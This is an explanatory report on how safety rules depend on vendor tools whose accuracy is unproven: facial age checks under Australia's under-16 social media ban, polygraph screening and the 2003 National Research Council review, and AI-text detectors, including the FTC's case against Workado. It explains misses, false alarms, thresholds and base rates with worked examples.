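# Safety rules that depend on vendors' tools of unproven accuracy

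## Which rules depend on vendors' tools, and how

Many safety rules require someone to determine something that can't be observed directly, such as whether a user is under 16, whether a machine wrote a text, whether a driver is drunk, or whether a hiring program disadvantages women. This is usually done with a vendor tool, a commercial product or service that detects, classifies or audits. The term applies whether the regulated company buys the tool or must supply it to others. For many vendor tools, nobody independent of the seller has shown how often the results are right, so the protection these rules provide is limited by an unknown error rate.

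Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required social media platforms such as Instagram, Snapchat and TikTok to take "reasonable steps" to keep children under 16 from holding accounts. The regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, does not let them rely on a typed-in birth date alone, so they buy age checks. According to Snap's *Implementing Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Law* (2025), Snapchat users can prove their age through a bank, with a photo of an identity document, or by taking a selfie, from which the company k-ID estimates an age range. Snap receives only a yes or a no, which protects users' privacy but leaves Snap unable to tell whether a user cleared the limit easily or narrowly.

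eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a progress report on the rule's first three months, illustrates the risk with a 14-year-old named Jackie. Jackie had given the platform a true age. The platform sent Jackie a link to an age check anyway, Jackie took the face scan the day before the rule began, the scan came back with 16, and Jackie kept the account. eSafety's complaint is that platforms which made this offer to self-declared 14- and 15-year-olds would have known that face scans err more often close to the limit.

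Inaccurate age estimates are part of the problem with Australia's under-16 social media ban, but the larger part may be that platforms often don't check ages at all. eSafety surveyed 898 parents in early 2026. Among those whose child still had an account, 66.8% said the platform had not yet asked the child to verify their age. *Australia's under-16 social media ban stumbles at the first age check* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that when testers opened 50 accounts with a declared age of 16, nine of the ten platforms never asked for proof.

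### Three ways a rule comes to rest on a tool

A rule can name the kinds of tool to use. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, lists the methods it considers capable of the "highly effective" age checks that the Online Safety Act requires. *Explaining age assurance* (Rijo, 2026) gives these as open banking, photo-ID matching, facial age estimation, mobile network checks, credit card checks, digital identity services and estimates from an email address. Each company still has to choose a product. Some US government agencies go further and require a polygraph test for certain jobs. An instrument records the person's breathing, blood pressure and sweating while an examiner asks questions, and the examiner judges from the traces whether the person is lying.

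More commonly, a rule requires a result without specifying the method, and the practical way to comply is to use a vendor's product. Under Australia's rule, eSafety prescribes no single method, but its suggestions include face scans, bank checks and email lookups from outside suppliers. Such online age checks use a document, a face or existing data to work out whether a user has reached a given age. A platform with enough engineers can build some of this itself, such as a model that infers age from account activity, but small platforms mostly cannot. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act likewise requires companies that offer generative AI to make its output detectable, without saying how.

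A rule can also give a tool's result legal weight. A breathalyzer estimates a driver's blood alcohol from a breath sample, and a reading over the limit can be enough to convict. A weaker kind of rule protects the company that installs the tool. The EU's new code of practice on AI-generated content sets out how to mark such content. Verfassungsblog's *The Problems with “General Purpose AI Detectability”* (2026) explains that once the European Commission approves the code, a company that follows it would be presumed to comply with Article 50(2). The presumption depends on the company using the right marking methods, regardless of how much AI content anyone can later detect with them.

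One rule can do several of these things at once, and which ones it does determines who should have checked the tool. If the rule names a method, the regulator has vouched for that method. If it only requires a result, the company that picks the product should check it, often with little to go on except the vendor's own figures. If a reading counts as evidence, the tool's accuracy may first come into question before a judge, when somebody already stands to lose a licence or a job.

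### What "unproven" can mean

A tool may be called unproven because nobody has tested it, but to outsiders, a tool whose developer keeps its tests private looks the same. *If reliable AI content detection tools become available, should we use them?*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, mentions a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in AI-written text) that OpenAI tested internally. It reportedly performed well, but little about it is public, so it is no more useful to a regulator than an untested tool. Sometimes a lack of data makes testing difficult. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Age Assurance Data Access Study* (2026) focused on access to data for training and testing, especially for software that estimates age from faces.

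Calling a tool's accuracy unproven may also mean that only the vendor has tested it. The same OECD essay cites a reported accuracy of around 90% for a tool that TrueMedia ran on images in US political content, and detection rates as high as 95% for Google DeepMind's text watermark. Both figures may well be right, but a developer that tests its own product also chooses the test material and which numbers to publish. A 95% detection rate alone also doesn't show how many human-written texts the tool would flag.

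Unproven accuracy is hardest to spot when a tool has done well in an outside test whose conditions differ from those of use. In 2025 the Age Check Certification Scheme, a British certification body, ran a trial of age-check products for the Australian government. Its volume on estimation, *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025), gives the best systems a mean absolute error (the average distance between estimated and true age) of 1.3 to 1.5 years. That figure comes from face images in "controlled settings" (the summary gives two totals for the number of image tests, 27,457 and 28,514). The trial also included school visits and mystery shoppers, and accuracy varied in poor conditions.

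A 15-year-old trying to keep a Snapchat account has a reason to retry a failed age scan, unlike a volunteer in a controlled test. eSafety found that some platforms allowed ten or more attempts, though good practice is no more than five. If a scan wrongly passes a particular 15-year-old one time in five and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one wrong pass is 67% after five attempts (1 − 0.8⁵) and 89% after ten (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Repeated scans of one face are not independent, so the true rise would be smaller, but the error rate per scan still understates the chance that a teenager who keeps trying will pass.

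### Misses, false alarms and base rates

A tool of this kind can make a miss, letting through a case it should have stopped, or a false alarm, stopping a case it should have let through. The invented figures below show 100 people taking a face scan for a service with an age limit of 16.

| | Under 16 | 16 or over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool blocks | 16 | 8 (false alarms) | 24 |
| Tool passes | 4 (misses) | 72 | 76 |
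| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The tool is right 88 times in 100, only 8 more than a tool that passed everybody. The separate error rates for children and older users are more informative. The tool misses 4 of the 20 children (20%) and raises a false alarm for 8 of the 80 older users (10%).

The base rate is the share of people tested who have the property in question, here the 20 in 100 users who are under 16. It strongly affects the share of blocks that are mistakes. In the table, a third of the people blocked are 16 or older. If only 5 in 100 users were under 16, the same tool, with the same error rates, would block 40 of the 50 children and 95 of the 950 others in a group of 1,000, so 70% of its blocks would be mistakes.

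The threshold is the score at which the tool's answer changes. If a platform passes only people who look at least 19, some of the four misses become correct blocks, and some of the 72 correct passes become false alarms. The extra three years are a buffer added to the legal limit to allow for the tool's error. Biometric Update's *Age assurance tech trial highlights providers for verification, estimation* quotes the Australian trial on a "grey zone" of higher uncertainty that extends two to three years either side of a limit. For a limit of 16, that zone includes the 14- and 15-year-olds the rule mainly targets and the 16- and 17-year-olds it is not meant to affect. No threshold serves both groups well. The trial's report accepts that a buffer makes wrongful blocks inevitable and that platforms will need another method to correct them.

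Counts of blocked accounts show very little of this. According to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026), Meta announced on 6 December 2026 that it had barred 1,536,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts belonging to under-16s. That figure is the total of the table's top row. It doesn't show how many children Meta missed, and describing all the accounts as "belonging to under-16s" assumes there were no false alarms. eSafety warns against inferring compliance from such figures, including the 4.7 million accounts that platforms reported removing or restricting by mid-December 2025.

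Age-check reports usually call a miss a "false positive" because they treat "over the age limit" as the positive result. Age Check Certification Scheme's *Measurement of Age Assurance Technologies* defines the false positive rate as FP/(FP+TN), the share of under-age people that the tool classifies as over the limit, which is 4 out of 20 in the table. Confusingly, it also describes this rate as the probability of "false alarms". In reports on AI-text detectors, a false positive is normally the opposite mistake, a human-written essay that the tool flags.

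Confusing the two can reverse a finding's meaning. Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST, ACCS* covers the first results from a new series of age-estimation tests at NIST, the US standards agency. In a scenario about buying age-restricted goods, false positive rates ranged from 0.047 to 0.353, depending on the vendor. A rate of 0.353 means that the tool let through about a third of the under-age customers, though a reader used to spam filters might think it means that a third of adults had to show a passport.

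### Who loses when the tool errs

The tool's errors most directly harm the people it judges. A child it fails to flag remains exposed to the harm the rule was meant to prevent. If it wrongly flags a 17-year-old, they are locked out or have to hand over an identity document to get back in. These harms do not fall evenly. Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial’s statement on bias called into question in data analysis* describes a Guardian analysis of the Australian trial's data, which found the software less accurate for people with an Indigenous or south-east Asian background. The trial's own report had found "no significant evidence" of systemic disparity across skin tones.

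The regulated firm risks a fine, which in Australia can reach A$49.5 million. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Stronger powers and double the penalties for world-leading social media law* sets out a plan to raise that to A$99 million. Wrongly passing one child does not put a firm in breach, because eSafety has to show that the firm's systems as a whole fell short. A firm that sets its own threshold also has a commercial reason to set it low, since it loses users when the tool wrongly blocks them and keeps the children it wrongly passes. eSafety reported that many children were wrongly passed and that there was no sign of widespread blocking of older users, which fits that incentive but does not prove it.

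The vendor can lose customers if its software makes a mistake, but the Australian duty falls on the platform, so the vendor doesn't pay the fine unless a contract passes it on. The body that measured or certified the tool risks its credibility, but only if somebody later compares its results with how often the tool is right in actual use. The regulator, eSafety, suggested face scans as one option, which could weaken its case if it has to argue in court that a platform that bought one still did too little.

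### Rules in force in late 2026

| Rule | Who must do what | Kind of tool | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, under-16 account rule | Social media platforms must take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts | Age checks by face, document, bank or account data | In force since 10 December 2025; under challenge in the High Court |
| UK, Online Safety Act 2023 | Services with pornography or certain other content harmful to children must keep children away from it | Age checks of the kinds Ofcom lists | In force; Ofcom's guidance dates from January 2025 |
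| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers of generative AI must make its output detectable | Watermarks, metadata, detectors | General start date 2 August 2026; code of practice adopted in June 2026 |
| California AI Transparency Act | Large providers of generative AI must mark images, video and audio and offer the public a free detector | Hidden marks and a detector | Start date 2 August 2026, after a postponement |
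| New York City, Local Law 144 | Employers that use automated hiring tools must obtain a yearly bias audit | Outside audit service | Enforced since July 2023 |
| India, rules on synthetic content | Large social media platforms must check and label AI-generated uploads | Detectors that work on any company's output | In force since 20 February 2026 |

Australia's rule is the least settled of the six. The official register lists the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Act 2024* (2024) as in force, but ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026) reported that the High Court began hearing two constitutional challenges on 3 November, one from a Sydney rights group and one from Reddit. On enforcement, Stanciuc's *Social media ban* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that Australia was set to sue Meta, TikTok,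 Snap and YouTube.

India's rules require the most from the technology. In February 2026 the government amended its rules for internet intermediaries, the companies that host or carry other people's content. A company that offers a tool for generating synthetic media must label the output and embed identifying metadata. A platform with more than five million registered users in India must ask each uploader whether the content is synthetic, use technical measures to check the answer, and label the content if it is synthetic. Such a platform risks losing its legal immunity for what users post if it knowingly allows violations. The rules don't set a maximum error rate for the check.

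An AI company can mark its own output and check for the mark later, but an Indian platform receives files from all generators, including files that were never marked and files whose marks someone has removed. To check unmarked files, the platform needs a forensic detector, which searches for traces that the generator left unintentionally. Verfassungsblog argues that forensic detectors can be the only remedy against malicious users and that the EU was wrong to make them optional, but concedes that they are currently unreliable. India's largest platforms must still use them to verify what users say about whether a file is AI-generated.

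## Checking what the polygraph measures

The traces that a forensic detector looks for can have more than one cause. US government agencies have long had the same problem with the polygraph, because a person's heart can race for reasons other than lying. Whoever writes or approves a rule should therefore ask whether the tool measures what the rule is about before asking how accurate it is.

The US Department of Energy was giving polygraph tests to staff at its national laboratories when it commissioned a scientific review from an outside committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on behalf of the National Academies. The committee's report, *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), found against the department's practice. The National Academies' press release was titled *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002).

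### How an examination works

The polygraph's sensors track heart rate, breathing and blood pressure, and detect sweat through the skin's electrical conductance. The examinee answers yes-or-no questions, and examiners call the resulting record the chart.

The examiner first interviews the examinee, going through the questions so that both understand them the same way. The examiner may also try to convince the examinee that the machine will catch any lie, often by asking for a lie about something trivial and then showing that the machine caught it. The National Research Council notes that examiners sometimes deceive the examinee in these demonstrations. *Utah Approach to Comparison Question Polygraph Testing* (Handler and Nelson, 2008), written for fellow practitioners, describes a version of the interview in which the examiner avoids accusation and also judges whether the person is fit to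 take the test.

People differ in how strongly they react, so the size of one reaction means little by itself. Examiners therefore compare a person's reactions to different questions. In the oldest format, they compare the reaction to a relevant question ("Did you rob the bank on Friday?") with the reaction to an irrelevant one ("Is today Monday?"). This format is weak because an innocent suspect also has good reason to react more to the question about the robbery.

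The comparison question test is meant to fix this. The examiner adds questions such as "Have you ever stolen a small object from your place of work?" and expects most people to lie or at least feel uneasy when they answer. In theory, an innocent person worries more about the petty theft than about the robbery, and a guilty person worries more about the robbery. In one variant, the examiner tells the person to lie on the comparison questions.

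In a concealed information test about a burglary, the examiner asks where the burglar got in and reads out five possible entry points, of which only the police and the burglar know the right one. Someone who wasn't there has no reason to react more strongly to it than to the others. Provided the details haven't leaked, an innocent person would react most strongly to the right answer by chance one time in five, and would do so on four such questions in a row about once in 625 times. The case for this test is much stronger than for the other formats, but it requires a known event with secret details, which an agency looking for spies among its own staff usually doesn't have.

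The examiner, a second reader or software scores the chart by coding the reactions under a standard protocol. Stronger reactions to the relevant questions count as a sign of deception, or at least as a reason to keep asking. The examiner may tell the person that they seem to have a problem with a certain topic, ask for an explanation, and repeat the questions. The outcome therefore depends on the interrogation and the examiner's expectations as well as the measurement.

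### Why arousal is not the same as lying

Inferring a lie from a polygraph chart takes several steps. Lying on the relevant question must cause a mental state that the comparison question doesn't cause. That state must change the body in ways the sensors detect, and the scoring must isolate those changes. The inference also fails if anything else can produce the same pattern. Better sensors would improve only the recording, and most of the problems are in the other steps.

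Fear of exposure raises blood pressure, but so can anger, anxiety about the test, or fear of a false accusation. The psychologist David Lykken objected that no set of bodily responses corresponds uniquely to deception. The National Research Council found no detailed tests, in polygraph settings, of any theory meant to explain why comparison questions work.

Some truthful people may be more likely than others to look like liars. The committee cited evidence that people who know they are under suspicion, or who belong to stigmatised groups, may react as examiners expect guilty people to react. The direct evidence on polygraphs is thin. In one set of 1,141 examinations from a Defense Department training school, false alarms among truthful examinees were significantly more common for African Americans than for white people, but the committee could find no research report on those data. A separate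 set of 375 tests showed no reliable difference in accuracy.

Guilty people can also change their own charts, because every signal the polygraph records responds to deliberate mental or physical effort. The spies a screening programme is meant to catch have the most reason to practise this. The committee could not establish how often examiners notice it.

### What the 2003 review found

The committee drew its accuracy estimates from 57 studies. Fifty were laboratory studies covering 3,099 examinations, with a median sample of 48 people. They mostly tested students, military trainees and other volunteers, typically about a mock crime. The other seven used 582 tests from real case files and checked the results against a confession or other strong evidence. Most of the relevant research fell below the standard that the main US science funders normally require.

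The National Research Council committee summarised each study with an accuracy index, which can be read as the chance that a randomly chosen liar's chart looks more deceptive than a randomly chosen truthful person's. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. The median was 0.86 in laboratory studies and 0.89 in field studies. These scores are not percentages of correct answers, which also depend on the threshold for failing and the proportion of liars among those tested. With the threshold set so that about 10% of truthful people failed, the share of liars caught ranged from 43% to 100% across studies. Differences in sample size, study quality or source of funding did not explain the spread.

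The committee concluded from this that, for specific incidents and people without training in beating the test, polygraphs separate lies from truth "at rates well above chance, though well below perfection". Critics who call the instrument worthless therefore overstate their case. But the committee also thought the estimates were too high. Volunteers in a laboratory have little to lose, and in the field studies, examiners often knew the evidence against the suspect. Confessions also bias the results. A guilty person who fails the test faces hard questioning, may confess, and then counts as proof that the test worked. If the person passes instead, they may never confess, and the case drops out of the study.

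None of this carried over to screening. An examiner investigating a missing file can ask, "Did you take the file home yesterday?", and both people know what a true answer would be. In staff screening, the examiner has to ask whether employees have *ever* revealed classified information to an unauthorised person, and someone who once grumbled about work to a spouse may not know the honest answer. Screening job applicants also requires inferring future conduct from past conduct of a different kind. The committee found no stated theory of why past drug use, or lying about it, would predict spying.

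Four of the 57 studies simulated screening, and the committee distrusted the best result among them. It came from a Defense Department study of the Test of Espionage and Sabotage, the version of the polygraph test that the Energy Department used on its own staff. Examiners caught 85% of the liars but also flagged 22% of the truthful people. They found out at once when they had wrongly flagged someone and could look for an innocent explanation. The researchers dropped some of these people from the data because of those explanations, but nobody looked for reasons to drop the liars who were caught. The true false-alarm rate was therefore probably higher than 22%.

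Only one available study reported on real screening, 769 tests of applicants for security jobs at Atlanta's airport. Its accuracy index was 0.81, in the bottom quarter of the results, and the study did not meet the committee's minimum standards. The questions concerned convictions, bankruptcies and recent marijuana use. Court records can verify some of those answers, but no comparable record identifies spies.

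Several studies also showed that examiners who correctly spotted a liar often could not tell which question the person had lied about. So an examiner may press a spy about the wrong topic, get the spy to admit some minor lapse, and be satisfied enough to close the matter.

### How many of the people flagged are guilty

Suppose an agency tests N people. Let *b* be the base rate, here the share who are guilty. Let *s* be the sensitivity, the share of guilty people the test flags, and let *f* be the false-alarm rate, the share of innocent people it flags. The test then flags N × *b* × *s* guilty people and N × (1 − *b*) × *f* innocent ones. Dividing the guilty by everyone flagged removes N:

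share of flagged people who are guilty = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The committee applied the same reasoning to 10,000 imaginary employees, 10 of them spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, higher than it believed real screening could achieve.

| Threshold | Result | Spies | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch 80% of spies | Fail | 8 | 1,598 | 1,606 |
| | Pass | 2 | 8,392 | 8,394 |
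| Set to limit false alarms | Fail | 2 | 39 | 41 |
| | Pass | 8 | 9,951 | 9,959 |
| Either | Everyone tested | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

With the threshold set to catch most spies, *b* is 0.001, *s* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.16, so about one flagged person in 200 is a spy. For even half of the flagged people to be spies, false alarms would have to fall from 1,598 to 8. No threshold achieves that without missing most of the spies. Under the cautious setting only 41 people fail, but 8 of the 10 spies pass. That setting classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but passing everybody without a test would classify about 99.9% correctly.

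The polygraph looks far better in a police station. If half the people tested there are guilty, then with the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate, 83% of the people flagged are guilty. A detective and a scientist can therefore honestly disagree about whether polygraphs work. The National Research Council calculated that the base rate affects this ratio more than the test's threshold or accuracy does.

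Agencies appeared to have chosen the cautious setting. The Defense Department reported that in 8,784 counterintelligence examinations, 290 people (3%) reacted significantly or gave substantive information, whereas a threshold that caught most spies would have flagged roughly 16%. Passing at the cautious setting provides almost no information, since the chance that an employee is a spy only falls from 1 in 1,000 before the test to about 1 in 1,245 after it. The committee nonetheless found that security officials widely believed passing clears a person of suspicion.

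### The case for using it anyway

The best defence of the polygraph doesn't depend on its accuracy. People who expect the machine to expose them may decide not to apply for a sensitive job, may behave better once in it, or may confess during the test. The Federation of American Scientists (2012) described how this worked at the Defense Department, which was by then running more than 43,000 tests a year. Most were uneventful. When a chart did show a significant response, the examiner asked for an explanation, and many people then volunteered damaging facts about themselves. Investigators can check an admission against other evidence, so it is useful even if the reading that prompted it was noise.

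The National Research Council's committee agreed that polygraph screening probably deters some violations and increases admissions, though it noted how little research there was on deterrence. It argued that these benefits come from what people believe about the machine. It found no evidence that people confess more readily when tested with a real polygraph than with an inert box they believe is one. An agency that relies on this effect benefits when the public overrates the test, and well-informed spies are the people least likely to be fooled.

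The belief also affects the people in charge. In Issues in Science and Technology's *The Limits of the Polygraph*, members of the study team recalled that many intelligence and law enforcement officials thought current tests would find most of the spies in sensitive posts. Officials who believe this may relax other precautions. The committee judged that three polygraphs over 15 years of spying would probably not have caught Robert Hanssen, a spy inside the FBI, before he did considerable damage.

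So the deterrence argument can justify using a polygraph in an interview, but not refusing somebody a job because of the results. The committee advised agencies that kept screening to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further.

### What the law did with it

Congress passed the Employee Polygraph Protection Act in 1988, largely because of doubts about the polygraph's validity for screening. The Act bars most private employers from using the test on staff or applicants, and courts mostly exclude the results as evidence. Government agencies still use it, and a federal agency may require an intelligence analyst to take one.

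The Energy Department partly changed course on polygraph testing. The Congressional Research Service (2007) reports that the department began its first polygraph screening in 1999 with about 800 people in high-risk programmes. Congress later extended the testing to thousands more. After the review, the department stopped general screening of applicants and staff without specific cause but refused to give up the polygraph altogether, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Energy Dept Will Significantly Reduce Polygraph Testing*.

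Congress took the opposite approach to border security in the Anti-Border Corruption Act of 2010, which requires Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the agency that includes the Border Patrol, to polygraph every applicant for a law enforcement job. Senators had heard that Mexican drug traffickers were sending their own people to apply. While the bill was pending, the Federation of American Scientists reported CBP's argument that fewer than 1% of applicants who passed a polygraph later failed the background investigation. That figure shows that people who pass one screen tend to pass the other, but not whether examiners screened applicants out based on the charts or on confessions, or how many honest applicants the polygraph had already turned away.

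The failure rate was high from the start. *Customs and Border Protection Polygraph Failure Rate Pegged at 60%*, a post on a site that campaigns against the polygraph, cites Senate testimony from March 2010, when the agency was testing only about 15% of applicants. In 2017 an Associated Press report in The Durango Herald put the rate at two in three, more than double the average of eight other law enforcement agencies. About 2,000 jobs were unfilled, partly as a result. CBP's commissioner agreed that the rate was too high but mainly blamed the quality of applicants. A union official later told Fox News that the rate was nearer 50%.

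The formula puts some limits on what this failure rate could mean, even though a failure rate is not an error rate. Suppose the test caught every liar and had the 16% false-alarm rate from the table. For two-thirds of applicants to fail, about 60% would have to be lying. That is possible, since the questions cover misconduct that is more common than espionage. If far fewer were lying, the false-alarm rate must be well above 16%. In a statement to Fox News, CBP objected to comparisons with other agencies and said more candidates were passing because it had refined its exam. If so, the failure rate depends partly on how the agency designs the test, as well as on who applies.

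Polygraph use has grown again since 2025, this time mainly to find people who talk to journalists. Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem promised more tests in March 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). The department's spokeswoman told Michigan Public (2025), "We can, should, and will polygraph personnel." *DHS Secretary Kristi Noem’s Anti-Leak Polygraph Directive Disclosed* describes the resulting order as the department's first screening programme to cover all its agencies.

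The Pentagon has wavered on polygraph testing. It dropped a sweep of officers and staff in spring 2025, within weeks of starting it, according to Salon's *Pentagon ends lie detector sweep as Hegseth faces leak probe* (2025). By October officials were considering random tests, but nobody had yet approved the plan, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. In 2026, investigators tested roughly 50 members of the Joint Staff, according to Loving's *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests* (2026). CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information* reports that some of the country's highest-ranking officers were tested in the inquiry, which concerned leaks about weapons stockpiles.

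The polygraph is better suited to leak inquiries than to general screening, because the examiner can ask about a particular disclosure and there are few suspects. But if exactly one of 50 people was the source, a test with the table's more sensitive setting would have an 80% chance of flagging that person and would also flag about eight innocent colleagues. Brian O'Neill, who spent 27 years at the CIA, warned in Defense One's *The Trump administration’s lie-detector campaign is more likely to hurt than help* (2025) that such tests may discourage candour inside agencies and divert investigators' effort. After the 2026 tests, he called them more theatre than fact in *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers* (2026).

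### Sorting other tools by what they read

The same check works for any vendor tool and sorts tools into three groups. Some detect a signal that someone added deliberately, such as a watermark. Some measure a physical quantity, as a breathalyzer does with alcohol. Others infer a hidden fact from outward signs. The polygraph belongs to the third group because, although its sensors measure physical quantities such as sweat, security rules rely on it to infer whether a person is lying.

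| Tool | What it reads | What the rule is about | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark or metadata reader | A mark the AI company added | Whether AI made the file | Placed signal |
| Identity document check | A birth date an authority recorded | The user's age | Placed signal |
| Breathalyzer | Alcohol in the breath | Alcohol in the body | Physical quantity |
| Facial age estimation | A face | The user's age | Inference |
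| Model of account activity | Posts, contacts, viewing habits | The user's age | Inference |
| AI-text or forensic detector | Word patterns or traces in a file | Whether AI made it | Inference |
| AI analysis of voice or face | Vocal stress, expressions | Whether the person is lying | Inference |

Most AI tools that safety rules now rely on either read signals placed on purpose or make inferences. Audits of hiring software belong partly to each group. Counting how many men and women a program selects is arithmetic, but deciding that a gap is unfair treatment is an inference.

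The main worry with a placed signal, such as a watermark, is what people do to it. Finding a company's watermark is good evidence that its model made the file, unless someone forged or copied the mark. A missing watermark proves little, because AI-made files often carry none. For a physical quantity, a laboratory can check the instrument against a sample of known strength, so the remaining question is whether the law has chosen the right quantity.

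Checking an inference requires cases where the truth is known, and these are much easier to get for some AI tools than for others. Age is the easiest to check because birth certificates record it. A laboratory can run thousands of faces of known age through a product and count the mistakes. For AI-text detectors, a tester can assemble essays of known origin, but a teacher with one disputed essay usually has no way to find out who wrote it. Lying is the hardest to check, because researchers can tell volunteers to lie about a mock theft but cannot recruit a representative sample of undetected spies.

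Machine learning doesn't remove that obstacle. A lawyer interviewed in Federal News Network's *Why agencies still use polygraphs* (2026) conceded that the polygraph measures physiology and not truth, but expected AI to produce something better. The critics in Sternstein's *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (2026) argue that AI scans of speech, vocal stress and facial expressions lack scientific backing and will compound the errors. For now the critics have the stronger case, because a developer training such a model needs recordings labelled by who was lying, and hardly any such labels exist for the people these programmes most want to catch.

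## Reading accuracy claims for AI text detectors

Vendors of AI-text detectors can quote exact accuracy figures because testers can assemble essays of known origin. In October 2023 the Arizona company Workado, then known as Content at Scale, advertised that its detector could tell human from AI-generated writing "with 98.3% accuracy". The figure came from a real test, but the text was quite unlike what most customers were checking.

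### How a classifier arrives at a score

Most commercial detectors are classifiers, programs that learn to sort new examples from labelled ones. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, built several and documented each step. They took 3,164 abstracts of scientific papers from before ChatGPT, paired each with a language model's rewrite, and trained a small model called RoBERTa-base to tell the two apart. Training adjusts the model's 125 million parameters until rewrites get high scores and originals get low ones, without anyone specifying which features to use. Vocabulary seems to matter a great deal, because a detector trained on one AI model's rewrites did worse on another model's rewrites the more the two models' word frequencies differed.

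The classifier produces only a score, so somebody has to choose the threshold. Nakajima and Mizuno set theirs so that the detector flagged 1% of human abstracts that it had not seen in training. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, write the score as *s* and the threshold as τ, which gives the two error rates exact definitions:

false-alarm rate = Pr(*s* ≥ τ | a human wrote the text)

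miss rate = Pr(*s* < τ | AI wrote the text)

A detector score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that AI wrote the text. Jabarian and Imas found that the threshold at which Pangram, a leading detector, best separated human from AI text was 0.0021 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels.

Some detectors work differently. The research group Epoch AI says GPTZero, another leading product, relies on how improbable the word choices are and how much that improbability varies through the text.

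### The case against Workado

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive advertising. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, two students in Norway trained the model behind Workado's detector for an undergraduate thesis and posted it online. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado told customers that the training material included blog posts and Wikipedia entries, and that the detector also worked on text from Claude, Bard and GPT-4. It had not tested the detector on those kinds of text.

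Sivesind and Winje report in *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models* that their model classified 98.2% of research abstracts correctly, caught 99.7% of the AI-written ones, and was correct in 96.8% of its flags. If half the test abstracts were AI-written, as in the training data, the model wrongly flagged about 3.3% of the human-written ones. A detector described as "98% accurate" could therefore wrongly flag one honest author in 30, even on the kind of text it was made for.

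On non-academic text, the students' best accuracy was 74.5%, and the model caught only 53.2% of AI-generated passages. The FTC confused the two measures in an April 2025 press release, which gave 53% as the "accuracy rate on general-purpose content". If both figures came from one test with equal numbers of human and AI passages, the model correctly identified about 96% of the human passages. Its main fault outside academic writing would then have been missing the AI text it was sold to detect.

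Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order* of 21 August 2025 bars the company from making claims about how well its detectors work without "competent and reliable evidence", sufficient in quality, quantity and timeliness. The company must keep its test data and protocols, its reasons for thinking the data suit the expected use, and records of how it kept training texts out of the test. For five years, it must also keep any evidence that contradicts a claim. The order requires emails to subscribers and yearly compliance reports but imposes no fine.

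None of this requires the seller to show buyers its evidence. The FTC's analysis of the draft order, *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), described a duty to post a statement of the supporting evidence online within a day of making a claim, but the final order has no such duty. Two advocacy groups also asked the FTC to require independent testing. It declined, saying the order already adequately addressed the alleged conduct. That may be reasonable for an advertising case, but a school choosing a detector still has to take the seller's word or find somebody else's test.

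### Questions to put to a percentage

A buyer or regulator who meets a figure like Workado's can ask:

- What kinds of text did the test use, and how long were they?
- What was the threshold, and who chose it?
- How much of the test material was AI-written?
- Did the error rates differ between groups of writers?
- Which version of the detector was it, and which AI models wrote the AI text?
- Which texts did the tester leave out, and how did uncertain verdicts count?

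The threshold alone can make a detector look excellent or useless. *Who Writes What* (2025) reproduces benchmark results in which Fast-DetectGPT, a free detector, flagged 47.3% of human texts at a threshold of 0.25, 23.2% at 0.5 and 1.7% at 0.95. If a vendor quotes its catch rate from a low threshold and its false-alarm rate from a high one, both figures are true, but no customer can get both at the same time.

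The FTC's 2024 case against Evolv, whose AI weapons scanners were in more than 800 US schools, involved the same trade-off between missed weapons and false alarms. The FTC alleged that the company falsely claimed its scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless belongings. In October 2022 a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that was then used to stab a student. School officials raised the sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate rose to 50%. The scanners flagged laptops, binders and water bottles, among other things. The proposed settlement barred Evolv from misrepresenting its accuracy, false-alarm rates or test results, and let certain schools cancel their contracts. The BBC reported that Evolv did not admit wrongdoing.

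Cases left out of an accuracy figure are harder to notice. Originality.ai, a commercial detector, returned an error instead of a score for some passages under 50 words, so Jabarian and Imas had to drop it from their comparison on short texts. A detector that returns no score for hard cases will look more accurate if the vendor counts only the texts it scored. Accuracy figures also depend on how "mixed" verdicts (part human, part AI) are counted. In one of Epoch AI's tests, GPTZero's miss rate was 10.8% if a "mixed" verdict on a fully AI-written passage counted as a miss, and 8.8% if it counted as a detection.

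### What independent tests have found

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) is the best-known study critical of these tools, and one of the oldest. It reported that detectors were more likely to flag human writing when the writer was not a native English speaker. The detectors it tested were from early 2023, but people still cite the result as though it described current ones.

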